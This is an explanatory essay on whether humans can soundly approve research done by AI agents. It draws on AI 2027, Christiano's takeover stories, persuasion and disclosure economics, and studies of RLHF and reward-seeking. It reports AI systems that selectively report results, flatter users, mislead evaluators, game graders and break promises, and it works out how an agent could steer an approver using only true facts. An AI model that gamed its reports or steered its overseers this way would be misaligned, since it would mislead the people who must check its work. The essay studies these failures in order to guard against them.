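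OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to shut down its training service counts against the claim that errors surface too late, at least for errors of that kind. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a reason why this could stop being true. Once AI systems do most things, almost all the "people" active in the world, in a loose sense that includes the AIs, oppose undoing the change and have the power to prevent it. Speed could have the same effect sooner. In *AI 2027*, a year passes inside the collective of Agent-4 copies every week, so a committee that met monthly would be reviewing about four years of their work at each meeting.

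### What a story can establish

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, which an abstract argument often leaves unclear. Its writers have to decide who learns what and when, which exposes gaps. AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Its writers had trouble producing a more robust good ending, which is some evidence that such an ending is hard to reach, although the trouble may also reflect the limits of their imagination.

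In both Christiano's second story and *AI 2027*, the most important question is whether people can understand evidence that contradicts the AI's report. Readers of Christiano's story asked why nobody rewards an inspector AI for exposing the plan to seize the cameras. He answered that this would work if the inspector could make people understand the danger. The story therefore needs plans that do not look clearly bad to humans even after someone has pointed out every catch. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will detect bad intentions much more easily, and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic".

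Describing a scenario does not show how likely it is. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. They are probably not independent, since people have little time to check the work in a laboratory where AI does most of it, so the real figure would be higher. Each added detail makes a story less likely, but tends to make it feel more real. Lifland told AXRP that this was part of the format's appeal, because readers find a scenario more pressing than an abstract argument. He also recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AIs have in the story.

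Choosing the most likely event at every step does not solve this. In Lifland's example, a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A careful scenario can therefore be too calm as well as too dramatic. Many different stories could contain the same five links, so the argument doesn't depend on details like a Chinese rival or a biological weapon, and it can be much more probable than any one story.

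The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. The year in the title was the forecasters' most likely year for AI that surpasses people, but their median estimates were later. According to AXRP's interview with Lifland, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything moved from 2028 to about 2030 after publication. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up all its software engineers to keep using, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the forecasts slightly again and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The update also listed clear misses. China has not merged its AI projects, which the scenario had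 it do by mid-2026, and a survey on how much the public cares about AI has shown no rise.

Such a record is a reason to take the group's forecasts of AI progress seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about human approval. The early chapters mostly extrapolate trends in computing and test scores, and a company could follow those trends exactly while its staff remained able to check the work. The vote, the fake tool and the jubilant committee are all in the part of the story that the writers call much less predictable.

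Critics have concentrated on the dates too. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal with exposing faults in the forecasting model, some of which the group corrected. He rejects titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value. A vivid account of one danger can also lead readers to think it is the main one. This objection was raised against Christiano's first story, but it applies to all of these scenarios. Someone who expects approval to fail because of a scheming Agent-5 may overlook an honest agent that leaves out the failed runs.

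### The comparison with hiring

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, takes a calmer view. He disputes the common claim that every AI company plans to have AIs do its safety research, and he compares using AI researchers to hiring people. There is a lot of work to do, and a sensible manager wants the most competent staff available, including those more competent than the manager. One risk is hiring someone whose work looks good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it. Shah accepts that the risks are more severe with AI, but he treats them as risks to reduce, as an employer would.

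People routinely approve work they could not have done themselves. A hospital director who cannot operate can still count a surgeon's complications, call the surgeon's former colleagues and ask a second surgeon to review a case. None of these checks depends on the surgeon's own summary. The comparison therefore supports human approval of AI research when it rests on independent evidence, but offers little support for approval by people who see only what the AI has selected.

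In some ways, AIs that do research are easier to evaluate than people. A laboratory can interview a model a thousand times and erase its memory after each interview, which an employer cannot do with a candidate. The investigators in the slowdown ending catch Agent-4 in much the same way. Others who defend comparing AIs to human employees add that employees also flatter their managers and chase promotions, and that a company can read much of a model's written reasoning.

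Kokotajlo's reply to Shah shows where the comparison starts to fail. He imagines a new employee who arrives as ten thousand copies and thinks 50 times faster than anyone else. Some of the copies join the personnel department and help choose and train the next recruits, so one bad appointment could shape every later one. Google is also far too large for its head to follow, but its staff are different people with different blind spots and rival interests, and any of them can go to the press.

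Copies of one model are much less useful as a check on each other than independent human reviewers are. If a human reviewer misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, two who err independently both miss it only 4% of the time. Any number of copies with the same blind spot would still miss it 20% of the time. Track records are also a weaker guide for AI agents than for employees, because a laboratory may replace its research agent within months. Good conduct on tasks where someone would have noticed cheating is weak evidence of good conduct on tasks where nobody would.

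Shah's approach is to anticipate the risks that the next systems will bring, deal with them, and repeat. He agrees that methods tested on AIs that could not take over must at some point work on AIs that could, but he expects that step to be much smaller than the gap between today's models and superintelligence. This is plausible if a laboratory finishes evaluating each model before relying on it to build the next, but OpenBrain does not do this. Its tests of Agent-3 are inconclusive, most of its staff assume the model is fine, and Agent-3 is already working on the safety of its successor.

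## How true but selected information steers an approver

An AI can bias a report towards approval without writing a false sentence. If it chooses which true results to include, a reader can check every statement against the records, find nothing wrong and still make the wrong decision. Economists and statisticians have worked out how much this kind of selection can influence a decision and what limits it.

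### One success out of twenty

Luck alone can produce a success, as with the 40 experiments in the invented project. If research agents run 20 tests of a filter that does nothing, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one positive result is 64%. Presenting only the positive test would be selective reporting, and the report would wrongly conclude from correct numbers that the filter works.

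How confident an approver should be in a reported result depends on the tests the agents left out of the report. Suppose 30% of filters work, and a single test comes back positive for 80% of working filters and 5% of useless ones. If the agents ran one test and it was positive, the approver should be 87% confident that the filter works. If they ran 20 tests and reported only a positive one, the approver should be 40% confident, because almost every working filter would produce at least one positive result, but so would 64% of the useless ones. An approver who requires 50% confidence should approve in the first case and refuse in the second, even though the two reports could be identical.

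Coding agents can produce this problem on a large scale. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A single test chosen in advance would have been statistically significant 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request invited selection, so these rates probably overstate what happens when someone asks a neutral question. But an agent can select a flattering result without setting out to, if it looks at the data, tries several analyses and revises them in light of the results. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the data had also influenced which analyses they ran.

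The same researchers measured selection on real data by resetting an agent and rerunning it on parts of the dataset, which nobody can do with a human analyst. They checked whether it chose the same analysis more often when the result looked good. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. Lucky results are then 2.42 times as common among reported results as they would be without selection, so a reported p-value of 0.03, meaning a 3% chance of so strong a result if there were no effect, should count as about 0.07. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working on data from a well-known economics paper, consistently chose the same analysis.

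Other evidence also suggests that selection varies. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex under a default prompt and a biased one, and found no statistically clear differences. Under the biased prompt, verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five in 20 runs for Claude Code, and from three to four for Codex. With so few runs, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

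### Steering a reader who knows the rule

An agent can steer a reader even when the reader knows exactly how it selects what to report and discounts its reports accordingly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who knows it, and the same numbers work for research.

Of 100 proposals, 30 are sound and 70 unsound. The approver approves any proposal that is at least 50% likely to be sound, which makes sense if approving a sound proposal brings a benefit of 1 and approving an unsound one a loss of 1. The agent wants as many approvals as possible. Before it knows which proposals are sound, it fixes a rule for marking proposals as "supported" and tells the approver the rule.

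| The agent marks as "supported" | Proposals marked | Chance that a marked one is sound | Approvals | Approver's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the sound proposals | 30 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| The sound ones and three in seven of the unsound | 60 | 50% | 60 | 0 |

The last rule is the best one for the agent. If it marks all 30 sound proposals and a share *x* of the 70 unsound ones, a marked proposal has a 30/(30 + 70*x*) chance of being sound. The agent wants *x* to be as large as possible without pushing that chance below one half, which gives *x* = 3/7. The approver knows that 70% of proposals are unsound and that the agent designed the rule to win approvals, but still approves 60% of proposals, half of which are unsound.

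The agent has used all the information in its reports to win approvals, so the approver gains nothing from them and would have done equally well by refusing everything. Yet discrimination, the approval rate for sound work minus the rate for unsound work, is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, which makes the approver look fairly good.

Stricter standards don't change this. If an unsound approval loses the approver 4 instead of 1, the approver should require 80% confidence. Under its best rule, the agent then marks only 7.5 of the 70 unsound proposals on average. Approvals fall to 37.5 and discrimination rises to 0.89, but the approver's net gain is 30 − 4 × 7.5, which is again zero. The stricter standard keeps out most of the unsound work, but the approver is still no better off than if it refused everything, because the agent adapts its rule to the new standard.

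None of this requires a false sentence, because the rule can be built into the choice of test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation, but decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. A research agent could likewise choose a test that every sound filter passes, along with three in seven unsound ones. "The model passed the refusal test" would then be true every time the agent reported it. The shorter refusal test in the invented project could have had this effect, even if the agents chose it only to save time.

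The result assumes that the agent wants approval whether or not the work is sound, that the agent and the approver start with the same estimate of 30%, and that the approver has no other source of information. It also assumes that the approver says yes when exactly undecided, although marking slightly fewer unsound proposals would make this last assumption unnecessary.

Above all, the agent must commit to a rule that the approver knows. Once the results are in, an agent that wants approval would prefer to mark the failures as "supported" too. If it could, the mark would mean nothing and the approver would refuse everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other way of communicating gives the sender a larger gain, so 60% is the most an agent could achieve with this approver. A less careful approver who assumed that "supported" meant "sound" could end up approving all 100.

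### When silence counts as bad news

Thirty years before that result, economists had found conditions under which selection does not work. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, and a buyer who decides how much to buy. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman discloses everything that matters.

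Suppose products come in ten grades, with 10 the best, and a seller can either prove the grade or stay silent. Sellers of grade 10 will prove theirs, because buyers would otherwise group them with sellers of worse products. Buyers then know that a silent seller has grade 9 at best, so sellers of grade 9 will prove theirs too, and so on down. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with buyers concluding that any silent seller has grade 1.

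Milgrom's proof is shorter, and he credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the facts justify. A rational buyer's opinions are also correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either.

In the invented project, the agents tested twelve promising filters for their effect on refusals, and four did badly. If the researcher had known that twelve sets of results existed and had been able to check them, a report with only eight would have led the researcher to assume the worst about the other four. The agents would then have gained nothing by leaving them out.

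Unravelling also relies on the buyer being able to buy slightly more after slightly better news, whereas an approver can usually only approve or refuse. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) points out that the seller of a good product may not mind being grouped with sellers of worse ones if the buyer will buy anyway. Suppose the value of a proposal is equally likely to fall anywhere between −7 and +3, so that 30% of proposals are worth approving. The agent can prove any true statement about a proposal's value, but it proves only that the value is above −3, whenever that is true. This covers 60% of proposals, and their average value is zero, so the approver has no reason to refuse them. The agent has no need to prove more about the best ones, because they are already approved.

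The agent again gets 60%, this time without committing to any rule. Titova and Zhang show that verifiable facts can replace commitment when the approver has two choices and quality varies continuously. Verifiable facts can't replace commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's original example, which has only two kinds of case. The agent would have to prove that each sound proposal was sound, and the approver would refuse the rest. Even with continuous quality, full disclosure remains possible, because if the approver refuses everything without proof of a positive value, the agent's best response is to provide that proof whenever it exists.

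A research agent has more freedom, because it also chooses what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who starts uninformed, chooses what evidence to look for and then decides what to disclose. This sender can still do as well as one who commits to a rule, provided the receiver has a suitable way to punish the sender.

### When the reader does not know what exists

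Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but the researcher with the two pages cannot, because a missing result may mean that the agents hid it or that they never ran the test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses the same kind of uncertainty to explain why managers can keep quiet about forecasts that would affect their company's share price. A manager with bad news can pretend to have no news because managers who have none cannot prove it.

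Suppose that 70 of 100 filters are safe and 30 are unsafe, and that an approver approves any filter that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Agents run a conclusive safety test on half of each group. They report every pass and don't mention failures. The approver sees 35 reports with a pass and 65 that don't mention the test. Of those 65 filters, 35 are safe but untested, 15 are unsafe and untested, and 15 failed. A filter whose report doesn't mention the test therefore has a 35/65, or 54%, chance of being safe, so the approver approves all 65. These include the 15 that failed, because their reports look the same as those for the 50 untested filters.

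If agents tested 90% of filters instead, silence would be much stronger evidence of a failure. Only 37 reports would be silent, and agents would be hiding a failure in 27 of them. The chance that a silent report concerned a safe filter would fall to 7/37, or 19%, so the approver should refuse all of them. This would block every unsafe filter, but also seven safe ones that nobody had tested. In this example, hiding a failure no longer gets a filter approved once agents test more than 57% of filters, provided that the approver knows how many they test. An approver who wrongly believed that testing was rare would still approve the unsafe filters.

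Agents can also conceal how long a project has been running. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a similar problem with trading records. A reader who doesn't know when trading began can't tell a short record from a longer one whose early losses are missing. In the invented project, the agents changed the refusal test on Wednesday. A report that started with that change could present every later result in full and look complete.

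*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists other obstacles to unravelling: disclosure may be costly, and receivers may be naive. Naivety matters here because unravelling requires a reader who notices what is missing and assumes the worst about it, whereas a busy approver may consider only what is on the page.

### What a register of runs would change

Medical researchers partly solved this problem with registration. Major medical journals require researchers to enter a randomised trial in a public register before the first patient joins, so readers can see that the trial exists even if its results never appear. A laboratory could do the same for its agents by having its computing system record the filter, the test and the measure of success before each run. The researcher would then see that there had been 40 runs, that 12 filters had refusal results, and that the test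 had changed since the first entries.

An experiment with AI auditors suggests how much logs and code can help reveal selective reporting. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked a language model to find flaws in research by two automated systems. One flaw was running several experiments and reporting only those with the best test results. From the papers alone, the auditor flagged 32% of the projects with this flaw and 25% of those without it. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%. A current model might do better with the logs than the 2025 model they used, but any auditor with only the paper would still lack the list of discarded experiments.

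A person may be unable to read the whole register, and Milgrom analysed this case too. If the salesman has *N* facts and the buyer can take in only *k*, the salesman can show the *k* most favourable, and the buyer will assume that the others are no better than the worst one shown. A researcher who sees the best three of 40 runs knows that the other 37 were no better than the third, but not whether they were mildly disappointing or included four that made the model dangerous. Random audits of the register could reveal some of what the researcher wasn't shown.

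Registering a test in advance doesn't stop an agent from choosing a convenient one. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medical registration as a setting where their commitment assumption is realistic. The agent in their model needs a rule that is fixed in advance and known to the reader, and a registered test is such a rule. If the agent may choose the test, it can register one that three in seven unsound filters will pass, run it exactly as planned and report every result. Registration therefore protects the approver much better if someone other than the agent chooses the tests.

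Gunsilius and colleagues note that fixing the whole analysis in advance would remove the agents' opportunity to select, but also much of what makes them useful. Recording each run just before it starts is less restrictive. Agents can follow up surprises, and readers can still count how many attempts came before the success.

### A chatbot that misleads with true facts

In the models so far, the sender's goal is a particular decision. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a sender whose only goal is to agree with the user. This is a model of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse whatever its user has just said. After every reply, the simulated user updates its beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

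Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, for example about whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and mentions one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points the other way. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic chatbot picks whichever best supports the claim the user just voiced. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the false claim.

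When the chatbot could invent evidence and every reply was sycophantic, this happened to half of the users. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made it rarer, but it still happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even if only 10% of replies were sycophantic. This is because each reply that supports the false claim makes the user more likely to voice it again, and a sycophantic chatbot can give such replies more often. When the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot gives evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can choose between two pieces of evidence, and at least one of them supports the claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

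Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and the user estimated from its replies how often it was. The warning helped but did not remove the problem. When 20% or more of the replies from a chatbot that told only the truth were sycophantic, informed users still became confident in the false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot. The truthful chatbot also misled informed users more often than the one that could invent evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication.

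These simulations do not show how often real approvers go wrong. The simulated user has no evidence except what the chatbot provides, whereas a researcher may be able to rerun an experiment. An approver may also read only one report, which gives a small bias less time to build up. But researchers who direct agents for weeks are in a similar position to the user. In the invented project, the researcher first told the agents that low-quality text was probably the problem. In the model, the chatbot can select evidence sycophantically only if it knows the user's opinion, so researchers might get a more balanced account if they did not tell the agents what they expected.

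### Agents with no fixed wish for approval

The agent in the persuasion model wants approval every time and knows exactly how much evidence the approver requires, which may not be true of today's research agents. The economist Karthik Tadepalli applied the model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian persuasion* and concluded that defining all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The 60% figure is therefore not a prediction about any laboratory.

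However, an agent can select results without aiming to win approval. Luo and colleagues found an example in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each uses an internal score to decide which of several experiments to take forward. The researchers gave each system five candidates, ranked by their results on the data used to develop them. They then swapped the final test scores so that the worst candidate had the best score. Good practice is to ignore final test scores when making this choice, so the swap should have made no difference. But after the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate in 49% of trials, up from none, and Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%.

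Neither system trained its models on the test data, and the researchers found no evidence that either deliberately chose the more flattering of two measures. The bias came from a scoring step that had access to the final test results. A developer could remove the bias by withholding those results from the scoring step, without changing any goals the system might have.

Many agents may have mixed aims, such as informing the person in charge and pleasing them. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) studies a sender who wants both to inform and to persuade. If the sender cannot commit in advance to a rule for choosing what to share, even a slight desire to persuade can cause a large loss of information. A mostly honest agent could therefore still tell the approver much less than it should in its reports.

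When the agent's aims are unclear, the approver also loses a protection that exists in the persuasion model. There, rational readers who know the reporting rule never do worse on average with the report than without it, because they can ignore it. This may not hold if they are wrong about the rule. Suppose the approver of the 100 proposals believes that the agent marks three in seven of the unsound ones, but a new version marks four in seven. The approver now approves 70 proposals, of which 40 are unsound, for a net loss of 10. Refusing every proposal would have avoided the loss, but the reports would not have revealed the change.

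Unravelling has the same weakness, because silence is bad news only if the agent would have reported good news. If an agent omits results merely to keep a report short, the reader can't infer anything about the results from their absence. In the example where agents test 90% of filters, a filter whose report gives no test result has a 19% chance of being safe if the agents hide failures, but still a 70% chance if they omit results at random. The approver should refuse in the first case and approve in the second, and so needs to know whether training has biased the agents towards approval.

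## Why AI-written reports lean towards approval

Reports lean towards approval if, over many projects, they leave out unfavourable results more often than favourable ones, or describe them more gently. One report isn't enough to show this. For example, the two pages on training filters mention the refusal test that the best filter passed but none of the four bad results. An unbiased writer who picked one result at random would also pick a good one two times in three, because eight of the twelve filters with refusal results did well.

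There is reason to expect AI-written reports to lean towards approval because of how developers train language models. Training rewards work that looks good to whoever scores it, and a model can get better at looking good without intending to mislead anyone. Scorers penalize the errors they notice, so the errors that remain can be the ones that resemble good work.

### The errors that scoring leaves behind

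A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's choices. The model writes two answers, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the learned grader, to predict which answer a person would pick. The grader then scores far more answers than people could read. Where an automatic check exists, such as a set of tests for a computer program, it can do the scoring instead.

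Training adjusts the model based only on the score, so it reduces the errors that lower the score but doesn't correct the ones the scorer misses.

Suppose a model writes 100 research reports, 10 with an obvious error and another 10 with a subtle one. The scorer notices 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in proportion to how often the scorer notices it. An approver who spots errors exactly as well as the scorer then reviews the reports.

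| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Approver catches | Approver misses | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After training | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 18% |

Training has halved the number of flawed reports, and slightly fewer get past the approver than before. But the share of flawed reports that the approver catches has fallen from 50% to 18%, even though the approver is as careful as before and the model has not learned to fool them. An approver who remembered catching half of the flawed reports would now trust their own review too much.

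The outcome is worse if some errors become subtle instead of disappearing. If training replaced more than two of the ten errors it removed with subtle ones, more flawed reports would pass review than before.

The example also assumes that the approver and the scorer have the same blind spots. An approver would do better if they knew more about the subject than the people who scored the training data, or if they used a check that training never included. The biologist who plotted the positions of a fly's legs had such a check.

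### What is true and what a person would believe

Training may give a model no reason to mention an error that its scorer misses, even if the model has information about the error. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI operates the building's devices to protect a diamond, and people judge its plans by what a camera in the room would show. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. But the AI correctly predicted what the camera would show, so its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering.

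An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator describes the AI's own picture of the situation in human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. The two give different answers only when a person would be fooled, and people can't reliably label such cases.

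Mistakes in the labels also lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 1,000 training cases and get 30 wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 970.

In the invented project, if asked whether the filter was safe, a human simulator would say yes, because that is what the researcher would conclude from the chart and the passed test. A direct translator might mention the four filters from the same family that weakened refusals. A system with the same logs could give either answer.

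This argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating what the AI already represents may be the most natural way to answer. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and simple fixes have run into counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the picture looks the same. But a simulator could also vary its answers, by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think possible.

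### When the scorer sees only part of the work

A scorer can miss something even if nobody tampers with a camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what the AI did. In its example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. If the user treats a log without errors as a fairly good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

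Lang and colleagues start from a common model of human choice. The probability that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more A is worth than B, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better one. They replace the real values of the outcomes with what the person believes the outcomes are worth, given what the person can see.

Research reports can fit this pattern too. Suppose a scorer thinks a short report with no refusal result has a three-in-four chance of describing a sound filter, worth 3, and a one-in-four chance of hiding a failure, worth −5. The scorer then values every such report at 1 (¾ × 3 − ¼ × 5).

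| What the agent does | Real value | Value in the scorer's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a failed test | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out a failed test | −5 | 1 |
| Describes a sound filter briefly | 3 | 1 |
| Describes a sound filter at length, with needless extra checks | 2 | 2 |

With β set to 1, the scorer prefers the hidden failure to the reported one 73% of the time, while someone who saw everything would do so less than 1% of the time. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the work appears better than it is. The scorer also prefers the long description of a sound filter to the brief one, although the brief one is worth more. This is overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues prove that if the events fully determine what the person sees, a system that is optimal according to the person's feedback but not in reality must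 show at least one of these effects.

"Deceptive" here refers only to the person's overestimate, whatever the AI intends. The overestimate also depends on the scorer not knowing how the agent behaves. Once agents describe every sound filter at length, a short report always hides a failure, and a scorer who realised this would value it at −5. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between real and apparent value vanishes if the scorer knows the agent's exact behaviour and reasons perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic. Developers who know what the scorer believes can sometimes correct for the missing information. In other cases, the feedback doesn't contain enough information to work out what the person wants.

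### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has such an effect on real people. The researchers gave small language models two kinds of task. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on examples of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

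Wen and colleagues tried two learned graders for the questions, one trained on judgements of this task and one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

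| Task and source of the training score | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific grader | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general grader | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

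The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. With the task-specific grader, evaluators caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% after, which is worse than random guessing, on questions that the model got wrong both times.

The trained models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their faulty programs were harder to read, passed the tests evaluators wrote, and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. So in these tasks, errors changed into forms that people missed. The prompts and training data contained no instructions to mislead anyone.

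The models were tiny by current standards, and a researcher deciding on an expensive training run can take longer than ten minutes. But giving more time to the people who provide the training scores may not be enough, because the task-specific grader had learned from evaluators without a time limit and still produced a more misleading model. The readers also had one advantage over an approver, since their passage contained everything they needed, whereas the researcher with the two pages doesn't have the logs.

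Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity. They used a method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a hidden trigger. It did no better than chance on their own models. This may be because those models had no distinct internal state for deception that the method could detect.

### Why research is a hard case

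Wen and colleagues could count errors because their tasks had known answers, which much research lacks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the argument to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The paper focuses on hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A lack of criteria alone doesn't make a task hard to supervise, since people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph even though few could define precisely what one looks like. They are much less reliable at judging how well a test on a small model predicts the behaviour of a large one.

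Even tasks that look clear-cut require such judgements. An agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test situations, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. In the invented project, anyone can check whether the filter's code runs, but it is much harder to judge whether the shorter refusal test was an adequate replacement.

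If the people who score such work have flawed judgement, agents trained on their scores will make mistakes that later reviewers are also likely to miss. Human researchers make mistakes of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than errors in human research.

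Optimisation pressure is the cause with the best experimental support. Training adjusts a model repeatedly towards whatever people approve of, which is a more direct pressure than scientists face when they write to please referees and funders. The errors that remain after training are mostly ones that people don't see.

Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent testing whether a model is secretly working against its developers might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. The agent that used one fruit fly's speed for the whole group made a similarly odd mistake. This problem may shrink as reviewers learn what to look for, although each new model could make new kinds of odd mistakes.

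Finally, a safety argument for a very advanced system might use concepts that people can't understand at all, so no reviewer could find any errors in it. This worry is more about future reports than today's. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

The argument assumes that the agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. An AI that did want to sabotage research could exploit the same blind spots. Even without sabotage, AI-written alignment research could contain more errors than comparable human research, even after people have reviewed it. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such errors, but in alignment research a laboratory might discover them only after a mistaken overall safety assessment had led it to release a dangerous model, especially if many reports shared the same error.

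### Measurements on newer models

Developers now do far more reinforcement learning than in 2024, much of it with automatic graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training teaches models to pursue whatever the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Normally, nobody can tell from a model's behaviour, because the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model trying to satisfy the grader acts the same way as one trying to satisfy the developers.

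The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

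| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models were successive versions from a single training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the documents were about harmless questions of programming style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely when these conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict did not involve the grader. According to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the honesty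 result also held in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports to avoid negative consequences.

The run included no safety training, so these rates don't describe the o3 that the public used. The documents may also have affected more than beliefs about the grader. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The person who approves a report is also not an automatic grader, and it is unclear how far a model that has learned to satisfy such graders treats that person as one.

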